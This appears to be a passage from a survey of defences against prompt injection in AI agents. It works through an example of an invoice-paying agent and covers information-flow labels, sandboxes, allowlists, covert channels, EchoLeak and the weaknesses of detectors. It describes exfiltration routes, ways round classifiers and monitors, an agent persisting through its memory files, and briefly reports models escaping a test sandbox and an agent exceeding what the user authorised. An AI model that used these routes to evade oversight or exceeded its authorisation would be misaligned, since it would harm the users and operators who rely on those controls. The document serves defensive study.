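An agent can leak information through its actions, even if it never copies a secret into a message. Suppose the plan sends Harlow a receipt only if no other supplier's invoice is overdue. The receipt contains nothing confidential, but Harlow can infer from its arrival that the company has no overdue invoices from other suppliers. Software that tracks only copied values won't detect this kind of leak.

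CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues. One used an indirect dependency like the receipt. In the other, the attacker triggered an error, and whether the program stopped revealed something about the data it was processing. The developers also discuss a timing leak, which their implementation reduces.

Costa and colleagues state the same limit formally. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, secret data does not affect the public result. This is weaker than noninterference because the choice of sequence may still depend on the secret. To prevent that, an agent would have to avoid all publicly visible actions after any tool call that might have read a secret. The invoice agent, which reads the confidential ledger before each payment, could then never email a supplier afterwards.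 For an accounts department, that is probably a bigger problem than a leak that reveals perhaps one fact per email.

### Wrong labels

All of these designs depend on someone labelling the data correctly at the start. Microsoft's released version of FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If an engineer gives the invoice agent a new tool for reading PDF attachments and forgets to label it, hidden text in an attachment reaches the planner as trusted data.

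Labels can also be too coarse. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains, when GitHub's MCP server labels what it returns, it marks everything from a private repository as trusted. That label is wrong for an outsider's bug report that a developer has saved there.

If the clerk pastes Harlow's email into her request, the privileged model reads the hidden text, and the company's safeguards all treat it as part of her request.

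The FIDES tests do not measure this risk. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo ever plants an injection in it, so no attack could be mislabelled as trusted. They chose this method to get a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### When the text has to decide the action

Some requests make the agent's actions depend on untrusted text. If the clerk tells the agent to do whatever Harlow asks in its latest email, no planner can write the plan without reading the email. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues report that FIDES blocks most of them, as intended. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this kind of defence. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action.

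FIDES offers a partial solution, in which the quarantined model picks from a short list of actions. For the invoice agent, the list might be to pay the invoice, query it or set it aside. The attacker then cannot add an action to the list, but he can still influence the choice. Even a yes-or-no choice may decide whether the company pays 5,000 euros for damaged goods.

Even a clear request may not give enough information for a complete plan. Suppose Harlow's email says the invoice is on a website, where the agent must log in with a one-time code that arrives in a separate email. The clerk would want the agent to fetch the invoice, but a program written from her request alone would not contain those steps.

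Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* test set from cases like this. All 60 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes and to follow at least one useful instruction from a third party. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require planning during the run, so a defence can do well there by holding the agent to its first plan. The table shows some of their results. The first three rows are for GPT-4o, while Meta SecAlign is a Llama model trained to resist injections.

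| Defence, on AgentDyn | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also scored zero on the other three models in the main comparison. *DRIFT* (2025) had already found that CaMeL completed none of six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, while DRIFT, which plans in advance but can revise its plan, completed 17.8%. The two findings are not fully independent, because Hao Li is the first author of both papers.

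*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the 60 AgentDyn requests by how much the user leaves open. In 12 the action itself is open, in 30 only its details are, and the other 18 are fully specified. CaMeL failed even those 18, so vague requests cannot fully explain its failures. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program, which cannot respond to what the agent discovers. Missing policies may also have contributed, since *AutoDojo* omits CaMeL from its own tests on these tasks on the grounds that it would need extensive policies for each area. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which CaMeL does when its policies do not allow an action.

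CaMeL can still be useful despite scoring zero on tasks chosen because they cannot be planned in advance. Paying invoices is mostly routine, and a company could have the agent set aside the few that require a login. For a general assistant, tasks that cannot be planned in advance may make up most of the work. *AgentDyn* acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the newest models, so its task completion figures are more informative than its attack success rates.

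### APEX and adaptive attacks

*APEX*, published in October 2026, tries to keep the protection without fixing the plan in advance. A model first turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each action's inputs may come from. The planner then reads untrusted text and chooses its own steps within the contract. For the invoice agent, the contract might allow payments that take the account number from the ledger and the amount from the invoice.

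APEX then makes two checks before an action takes effect. It traces every input back through the recorded tool results and rejects any that it cannot reconstruct under the contract. It also plants decoys. In the Harlow email, for instance, it could replace the attacker's account number with a random marker. A proper payment takes its account number from the ledger, so if the marker turns up in a payment request, the agent has used the email where it should not have.

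The paper reports that no attack succeeded against APEX on five of six test sets, and that 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth. When there was no attack, the protected agent completed 86.6% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 88.7% for the unprotected one.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues complained that nobody had systematically tested defences of this kind against attackers who adapt to them. *APEX* reports one such test on a selected part of ASB, using AutoDojo to revise the injected texts.

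| Defence, on part of ASB | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 86.3% |
| CaMeL | 10.8% | 26.3% |
| APEX | 0% | 0% |

The figures for CaMeL are puzzling, because a better-worded tool result should not be able to add a call if the privileged model writes its program before it sees any tool result. ASB places the attacker's tools alongside the legitimate ones, so some harmful calls may have been in the program from the start, or the policies may have been too loose. The success rates alone do not show whether the weakness is in CaMeL's design or in its setup for this test. Either way, a company that installs CaMeL cannot assume it will get the published guarantee without doing the policy work.

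APEX's zeros also need caution because its developers ran the tests. The contract is reliable only if the model reads the request correctly, and according to the paper, a request to carry out the to-do items in an email does not fit into a contract. The paper also excludes harm that the contract permits, such as a false amount from Harlow's invoice that is within the company's limit. An attacker who knew about APEX would presumably aim for this kind of harm.

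### Use in products

Microsoft and Google have both brought these ideas into widely used software, but so far only in part. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Once they do, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model by default and sends it to a quarantined one.

GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for labels, which users must enable. According to Microsoft, the agent keeps one label for its whole context, updates it after each tool result and checks it before certain calls. The feature does not yet cover all tools, and the only MCP server it supports is GitHub's.

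In Chrome's browsing agent, by contrast, the model that plans actions reads web pages. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that this makes it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. A second model, the critic, vets each proposed action and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. Parker says the design draws partly on the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. Google Cloud gives a similar account of the critic in Chrome's auto browse feature.

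A critic of this kind would probably stop an agent that tried to email the ledger to a stranger while paying invoices. It would be much less useful against the original Harlow attack, in which the agent makes a payment the clerk asked for. The description would not distinguish the attacker's account from Harlow's unless it included where the account number came from.

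## Sandboxes and the channels that stay open

Isolation limits what the agent's software can reach, on the assumption that hostile text has already hijacked the model. The limits apply whether or not this has happened, so they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

Suppose the company now lets the invoice agent write and run small scripts on a server to convert suppliers' scans and unusual file formats into text. A hijacked agent can then run any program the server permits, as well as misuse its mail and payment tools.

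### Files and processes

A sandbox isolates the agent's programs and limits what the agent can read, write and modify, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent engineering. Coding agents like Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, so one task cannot contaminate another.

Google's gVisor is one way to build such a boundary. A program normally opens files and network connections through requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. gVisor places a substitute kernel in between to intercept and filter these requests. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents that uses gVisor. Maiti puts the slowdown at 20 to 40% for file reading and 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, which is little compared with the half-second to three seconds a model takes to answer.

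A sandbox around the invoice agent prevents damage to the rest of the server. Hostile text in an attachment may still lead the agent to run a harmful script, but the script cannot read the payroll files or tamper with the payment software. A sandbox can also stop an attack from continuing after the session ends. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how a hijacked agent in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, can edit its own memory files so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart. If the sandbox makes those files read-only, or discards all changes after each task, the attacker's edits cannot carry over to the next run.

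Many agents run without this protection. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes in SC Media that sandboxing is optional in both OpenClaw and Claude Code, and that OpenClaw's own documentation describes its sandbox as imperfect. Containment also failed in 2026 without any injection. For example, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recounts how models escaped their sandbox in July during a test of their hacking abilities.

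Even a perfect sandbox has to let the agent do its job. The invoice agent pays suppliers, so its sandbox must leave a channel open for payment requests, and the payment to the false Harlow account goes through that channel.

### Credentials outside the agent

If the password for the payment service is in a file on the server, a script can copy it. An attacker who gets the password can make payments from his own computer, even after the company has shut the agent down. Such files are easy to overlook. Maiti found twelve keys in the start-up file of one agent in a fleet of nine.

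A credential proxy keeps the password in a separate program:

1. The agent sends the proxy a request with no password in it.
2. The proxy checks the request's destination, size and frequency, adds the password and forwards the request.
3. The proxy returns the answer to the agent and keeps the password.

If the proxy holds the key, an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot steal it and can use the proxy only while he controls the agent. He can still make an unauthorised payment during that time. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised.

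McKerchar points out that the agent still writes the request and chooses its destination, so a proxy that adds the password to any request could send the password to an attacker's server. He recommends sealed tools, where the agent only picks an operation and fills in its parameters, and a separate program builds the request and fixes the destination. He found no single project that offers the complete design, though Sophos sells security products and has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

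The invoice agent's payment tool already comes close to this, but the Harlow attack changes a parameter that the model still fills in.

### Outbound network rules

A script that can read the suppliers' bank details could send them to any address on the internet. Outbound rules prevent this by blocking every destination except those on an allowlist.

A sandbox's network rules have to be kept where the agent cannot change them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training coding agents, warns that a model can see and remove the settings that direct its traffic through a proxy, so the network itself has to enforce the restriction. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, combines a proxy with a firewall that rejects any traffic from the agent's account that tries to bypass the proxy. Before each run, test software attempts forbidden connections,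 including by known workarounds, and confirms that permitted ones still work. If a required check fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start a new one. A company could run the same checks before giving an agent real work.

Allowlists vary greatly in length. Maiti's research and development agents may contact only three outside services. *Permission Denied* allows 205 domains because software developers download code from many places. Its list is adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web.

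The invoice agent needs to connect only to the mail server, the ledger, the payment service and the model provider. If the sandbox allows only those four connections, the agent's scripts can no longer send data directly to an attacker, but the data could still reach one by email, because the mail server delivers to any mailbox.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to whoever owns the program. He assumed that access rules already keep the program away from anything it is not authorized to use. The program can still do its work badly or leak the data the customer gave it. Bad work shows up as wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

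He sorted the routes for a leak into three categories:

- **Storage**, such as a file that the program writes and another program reads later.
- **Legitimate channels**, which the program needs for its work. His example is the bill for the service. Its owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode data in it.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

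Forbidding the program to call any other program would close all of these, but Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical because it would prevent the program from using even the operating system.

A hijacked invoice agent can act as if it had been written to steal, and confinement has to work whatever the cause of the leak. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the agent's outgoing mail can carry leaked data. Suppliers have to receive receipts and queries, and an intruder in Harlow's mailbox would read them too.

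Lampson's solution, called masking, is to have the customer rather than the program determine everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer would calculate the amount of the bill from published prices. Similarly, the company could have ordinary software write the receipts from a template.

A template limits how much a hijacked agent can leak in each email. An 18-digit account number contains log₂(10¹⁸), or about 60 bits, and a free-text email can hold hundreds of such numbers. If the template leaves the model only one field to fill in, an amount of up to 5,000 euros in whole cents, that field has 500,000 possible values, or about 19 bits. The agent would then need four receipts to leak one account number. If software takes the amount from the order in the ledger, the model decides only whether and when to send the receipt. Ignoring the timing, that is at most one bit, so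 the same leak would take about 60 receipts.

Lampson estimated that a restricted bill could carry "a few bits or tens of bits". He suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage should limit the covert channels' capacity instead of trying to close them. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

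Lipner's optimism about legitimate channels still seems right for receipts, but it doesn't extend to a query about a damaged delivery, where the useful part is the free text. The company could have a clerk approve each query before it goes out, or use information-flow labels to block the risky ones.

### Wording against network rules

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions to the model with rules on the network. The researchers built an agent on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and gave it a tool for making web requests. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an injected instruction to send a secret from its context to the attacker's server. The researchers counted a leak whenever that server received a request.

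They tried 16 variants of the attack, 30 times each. The agent leaked in 423 of 480 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a normal-looking summary, which fits Lampson's remark about leaks leaving no sign.

The researchers then took one variant and added defences, again with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret reached the attacker |
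|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

With both prompt defences, the secret still leaked in more than half of the runs. These figures are a poor guide to current models, many of which would rarely follow such simple injections. The experiment also made the attack easier by putting the secret directly in the context and using a minimal system prompt.

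The allowlist result depends much less on the model. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and software blocked it every time, regardless of the reason for the request. A model more easily misled by injected instructions would have leaked no more. However, Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's address that was plainly not on the list. The test therefore shows that an allowlist blocks addresses outside it, but doesn't show how often an attacker could find a way through a permitted site. They warn of legitimate sites that an attacker has compromised and trusted sites that forward requests elsewhere.

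They also tested filters that look for suspicious addresses or for secrets in outgoing requests. Again nothing leaked, but these results are harder to interpret. The address filter's blocklist included a word from the path on the test's own collection server. With the two filters for secrets, the agent attempted the leak in only 23.3% and 0% of runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious requests when such monitoring is active, but in the set-up they describe, the model has no way of knowing about the filters.

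### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the company Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in detail in *EchoLeak*.

An outsider only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, confidential data could reach the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past a classifier meant to detect injections and a filter on links in Copilot's answers. The last barrier was an allowlist of addresses from which the employee's browser could load content. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that could forward requests to an outside server, and the data left through that service.

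Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it against real victims. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though this means Copilot ignores some relevant information.

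Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection causing data theft in a production system. That seems too strong, since Willison wrote at the time that researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products. The paper's title claims only that EchoLeak was the first such attack to need no click.

An allowlist like the one in *Silent Egress* would not have blocked this leak if it had included the Teams service. Whoever writes such a list has to ask what each permitted service will do with the data it receives, and whether strangers can read the result. GitHub, for example, is on the list for Maiti's research and development agents, and anyone can publish there.

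### Removing one of three capabilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft, and writes that the vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route by which the data left. Those fixes don't protect people who combine tools from different vendors, because no single vendor controls the combination. One MCP server for GitHub had all three capabilities by itself, since it could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

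The invoice agent also has all three parts of the trifecta: the ledger, the suppliers' email and its outgoing mail. It can hardly work without the first two, so the company would have to restrict the outgoing mail. But the trifecta concerns only data theft, and even without outgoing mail the agent could still pay 3,200 euros to the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

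- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

A payment changes state, so it falls under C. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check, so the invoice agent should not make payments unsupervised.

Meta uses the example of an assistant that manages a user's email and gives three ways to make it safe. The assistant can read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It can work without access to private data or sensitive systems, which removes B. Or it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft, which restricts C.

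Trusting particular senders and recipients is risky because their accounts can be compromised. Harlow, a long-standing supplier, would be on any trusted list, but an intruder in its mailbox can send the hostile text and receive the stolen data. Human approval is the stronger option for payments, although Meta acknowledges that users sometimes confirm warnings blindly.

A company might also have an agent read the mail in one session and make the payments in another, with a fresh context. Hostile text could still distort the values passed between the sessions, as in the two-model designs. Meta does allow an agent to change configuration within a session. For example, the agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

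In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes of state and not just data theft. He soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changes of state as safe, although this pair can do harm without any private data. If an agent can read the department's mail and reply from its address, hostile text could lead it to send customers false payment instructions, even if it has no access to the ledger or the bank. Maiti also cites research in which injections drove agents into endless loops of actions with a success rate above 80%. Such loops use up computing time and money even if no data leaves.

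The security researcher Ariel Fogel raised the same objection at a conference in 2026, saying that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026). He considers both rules helpful for reducing the blast radius, the most harm that one hijacked agent can do, but not complete defences. Meta does not claim that the rule is complete either, and says it does not cover lesser consequences such as false information in an agent's answer. For the invoice agent, the rule therefore does not cover the false message to the clerk about Harlow's new bank, which could be costly.

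### A design that ranks its own layers

Maiti's design, published in March 2026, combines all the kinds of isolation described above. He developed it for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, which ran on OpenClaw and used Claude as their model. It has four layers:

1. A gVisor sandbox for each agent's programs.
2. A proxy that holds the credentials.
3. A separate allowlist of destinations for each type of agent, enforced by the network.
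4. A prompt framework, which labels untrusted content and tells the model how to treat it.

He ranks the fourth layer as the "most brittle" because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to read its input. The other three work at levels that an agent cannot manipulate through language. If the model follows an injected instruction, they still keep the raw credentials from it, block unapproved destinations and confine its programs. The measurements in *Silent Egress* are consistent with his ranking.

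There is less evidence that the whole design works than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls the full version the "current migration target". The newest version in use, dated 9 March, logged outgoing connections and filtered the domain names that agents could look up. It had no gVisor sandbox, credential proxy or per-agent allowlist. It also had written rules in the agents' instructions, which belong to the layer that Maiti trusts least.

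He also argues that the four layers directly mitigate nine of eleven problems that other researchers had documented in OpenClaw agents. He bases that figure on matching each problem to a layer, not on attacking the finished system. In one case, a deceived agent sent a libellous message to its whole mailing list, which he would prevent with an allowlist that blocks outgoing mail. That would not work for the invoice agent, which has to write to suppliers.

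The fleet also included an agent that checked the others for exposed passwords and wrong settings. It found four serious problems, which the company fixed the same day. The agent could log in to all nine machines to do this work, so an attacker who hijacked it would have a way into the whole fleet. Maiti restricted its account and recorded its actions in a log that it could not alter, but he accepts that these measures do not remove the danger.

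## What detection catches and what it misses

Detectors, unlike sandboxes and allowlists, depend on recognising an attack. They can examine incoming text, the action the agent has chosen, or the agent's behaviour over days and weeks.

A content classifier screens each tool result before it enters the agent's context. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each text, and if the score is above a threshold, software drops the text, stops the task or adds a warning. The classifier receives the hidden text in the Harlow email and may well recognise it as an instruction planted for an AI system. But it has no access to the ledger, so it cannot tell whether a statement that Harlow has changed banks is true.

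An action check compares a tool call with the user's request after the agent has requested the call and before software carries it out. Like Chrome's critic, it has difficulty catching the payment to the attacker, because the clerk did ask for payments.

Anomaly detection compares the agent's behaviour with a record of what it normally does, such as how many payments it makes and to whom. A payment to an account the company has never used would stand out, but so would the first payment to a supplier that really has changed banks.

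### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Most documents an agent reads are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a large company's invoice agents read 10,000 documents a day, of which 5 are hostile, and a classifier catches 95% of the hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 2.3% of the harmless ones. Paul and Nandy report the 2.3% rate for the classifier in their six-agent system, and the other figures are assumptions.

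| | Documents per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | 4.75 |
| Harmless | 9,995 | 229.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 234.6 |

About 5 of the 235 alarms are real, or 2%. If *r* is the share of documents that are hostile, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

`share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)`

Catching every hostile document would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.1%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,100 harmless documents.

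If a clerk spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes almost 20 hours of work a day. If software drops the flagged documents instead, the agents lose 230 legitimate ones a day. A task in which the agent reads 40 emails has a 61% chance of at least one false alarm.

The company can reduce false alarms by acting only when two detectors both raise an alarm. Suppose the second detector catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. The company would then get about 4.3 real alarms and 2.3 false ones a day, so 65% would be real, but it would miss about five hostile documents a week instead of two. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

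Another option is to check only the actions that matter. Suppose the 10,000 documents lead to 300 payments, and each of the 5 hostile documents causes one of them. With the original error rates, there are 4.75 real alarms and 6.8 false ones, so 41% are real. If only one of the hostile documents causes a payment, the share of real alarms falls to 12%, but there are about eight alarms a day, few enough for a clerk to check each one properly.

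### Classifiers tested on agents' tool results

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu obtained harmless examples by replaying the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attack, and planted known attacks in the same data to obtain harmful ones. Liu also tested the detectors on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code containing injections.

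The table shows six of the detectors. The false alarms are given at each detector's standard threshold. For the last three columns, Liu reset the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts triggered an alarm.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks with a false alarm, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
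| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly all the AgentDojo attacks at this threshold. At its standard threshold, PIGuard also gives the highest possible score to a tool result that only confirms a password update.

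Liu traced PIGuard's high BIPIA score to its training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA texts. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts containing those attacks and 55.8% of the texts containing attacks it had not seen, so familiarity with the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent test sets, had trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, though Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. A company should therefore test detectors on its own agent's tool results.

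Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but with a sample of that size, its true false-alarm rate could be about 0.9%. In the example above, that rate would produce 90 false alarms a day. Its measured rate on τ-bench was 0.7%.

The tested attacks did not adapt to the detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues would lower them. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that classifiers that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks. It compares their task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The false statement about Harlow's bank is an example of a lie that is hard to detect without that context.

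Harmless text can also resemble an attack. A supplier who writes "please disregard our previous invoice" is giving the accounts department a legitimate instruction. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector could score above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and still block about a third of harmless prompts on security topics. They trained three detectors, and none achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts at any threshold. Training on more harmless examples that looked like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar artificial prompts, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so these results don't provide an estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary mail.

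### What false alarms cost the user

How a detector responds to an alarm matters as much as how often it raises one. If it discards a whole email to block an injection, the agent also loses any legitimate content, such as an invoice. Help Net Security reports that under one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE's training method. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of the user's tasks, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

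False alarms can also disrupt an agent when there is no attack. *WARD* (2026) tested detectors on web agents doing ordinary tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, a rival detector raised false alarms on 11.6% of steps and reduced task performance by 9.8%. For WARD's own smallest detector, the figures were 0.2% and 0.25%. Although this comparison is WARD's own, it shows that some detectors can run on every step with little loss in performance.

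### Checking the agent's actions

The most detailed public figures for an action check come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model classifier that takes over most decisions about whether the coding agent may proceed. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For riskier calls, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the call, it examines the same information again and reasons at length.

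| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. The 17% miss rate was measured on 52 cases in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised without any attacker involved. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

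A false alarm here usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. As with Chrome's critic, this keeps hostile text from reaching it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier cannot determine where the agent got a value. It could not distinguish Harlow's account from the attacker's, because the ledger entry is a tool result.

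*ActGuard* (2026) does the opposite. Its verifier reads the user's request, all earlier tool results and the proposed action, and is instructed to treat the tool results as untrusted. It could compare the account number in the payment with the one in the ledger, but it would also read the attacker's text.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands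 through.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. With auto mode off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, the test shows little about what it added. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about action checks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without Codex's automatic reviewer and 5.83% with it. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

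Attacks designed to defeat the classifier got past it more often. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic revised the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

Some checks use written rules for known dangerous actions. *LivePI* (2026) added seven custom rules to an OpenClaw agent, covering actions such as those involving crypto wallets, private information and email. With these rules and the system's standard ones, no attack in the test suite succeeded. On 123 ordinary tasks, the review rate was 0.89% and the block rate 0.11%. The custom rules were written for the risks in those tests, so the perfect score shows that they covered those risks. A company would have to identify its own risks.

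### Unusual behaviour over time

Paul and Nandy tested an anomaly detector on the six-agent system they had used to test message signing. The detector compared the messages between agents with a map of which agents should normally contact each other, and looked for unusual volumes, content or sequences. Used alone, it reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%, but reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results only from 43% to 38%.

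This difference makes sense because an attack that sends work to the wrong agent changes the pattern of messages, while a hostile document can make an agent do its usual work with a wrong value. A detector that watches only message patterns would miss the payment to the false Harlow account, just as RATION's running totals would. To catch it, the company would have to record which account each supplier normally uses.

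The detector also needs time to learn what is normal. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents therefore run for at least a month before their detectors are ready, and any attacker activity during that time may become part of the baseline.

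### When the detector reads the attacker's text

A language model used as a detector can be vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the agent it protects. In October 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported such a case, which Adrien Merveille, technical director of Check Point in France, had described to it.

According to Merveille, a company had AI agents check its security logs for signs of an attack. Attackers hid text in data that the logs record. An agent read the text as an instruction and stopped recording activity from the attackers' address. The attack went unnoticed, and more hidden text later led the agent to resume normal recording.

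This is a practitioner's account. Clubic does not name the company or cite a technical report, and Check Point sells AI security products. Still, the weakness is plausible, because outsiders can write text that ends up in logs, and the agent apparently had permission to change what the company recorded. An agent that could only read logs and raise alarms could still miss an attack, but it could not erase the record.

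Merveille also cites tests by Check Point's subsidiary Lakera, which gave 128 models about 3,000 malicious requests each. The best model still complied with 8.3% of them. These tests cover more than injection and do not measure detectors, but they suggest that using a language model as the guard does not remove the problem.

### The formal limits of filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* whether a filter that uses little compute can always protect a more powerful model. Their answer depends on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but nobody can solve one without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

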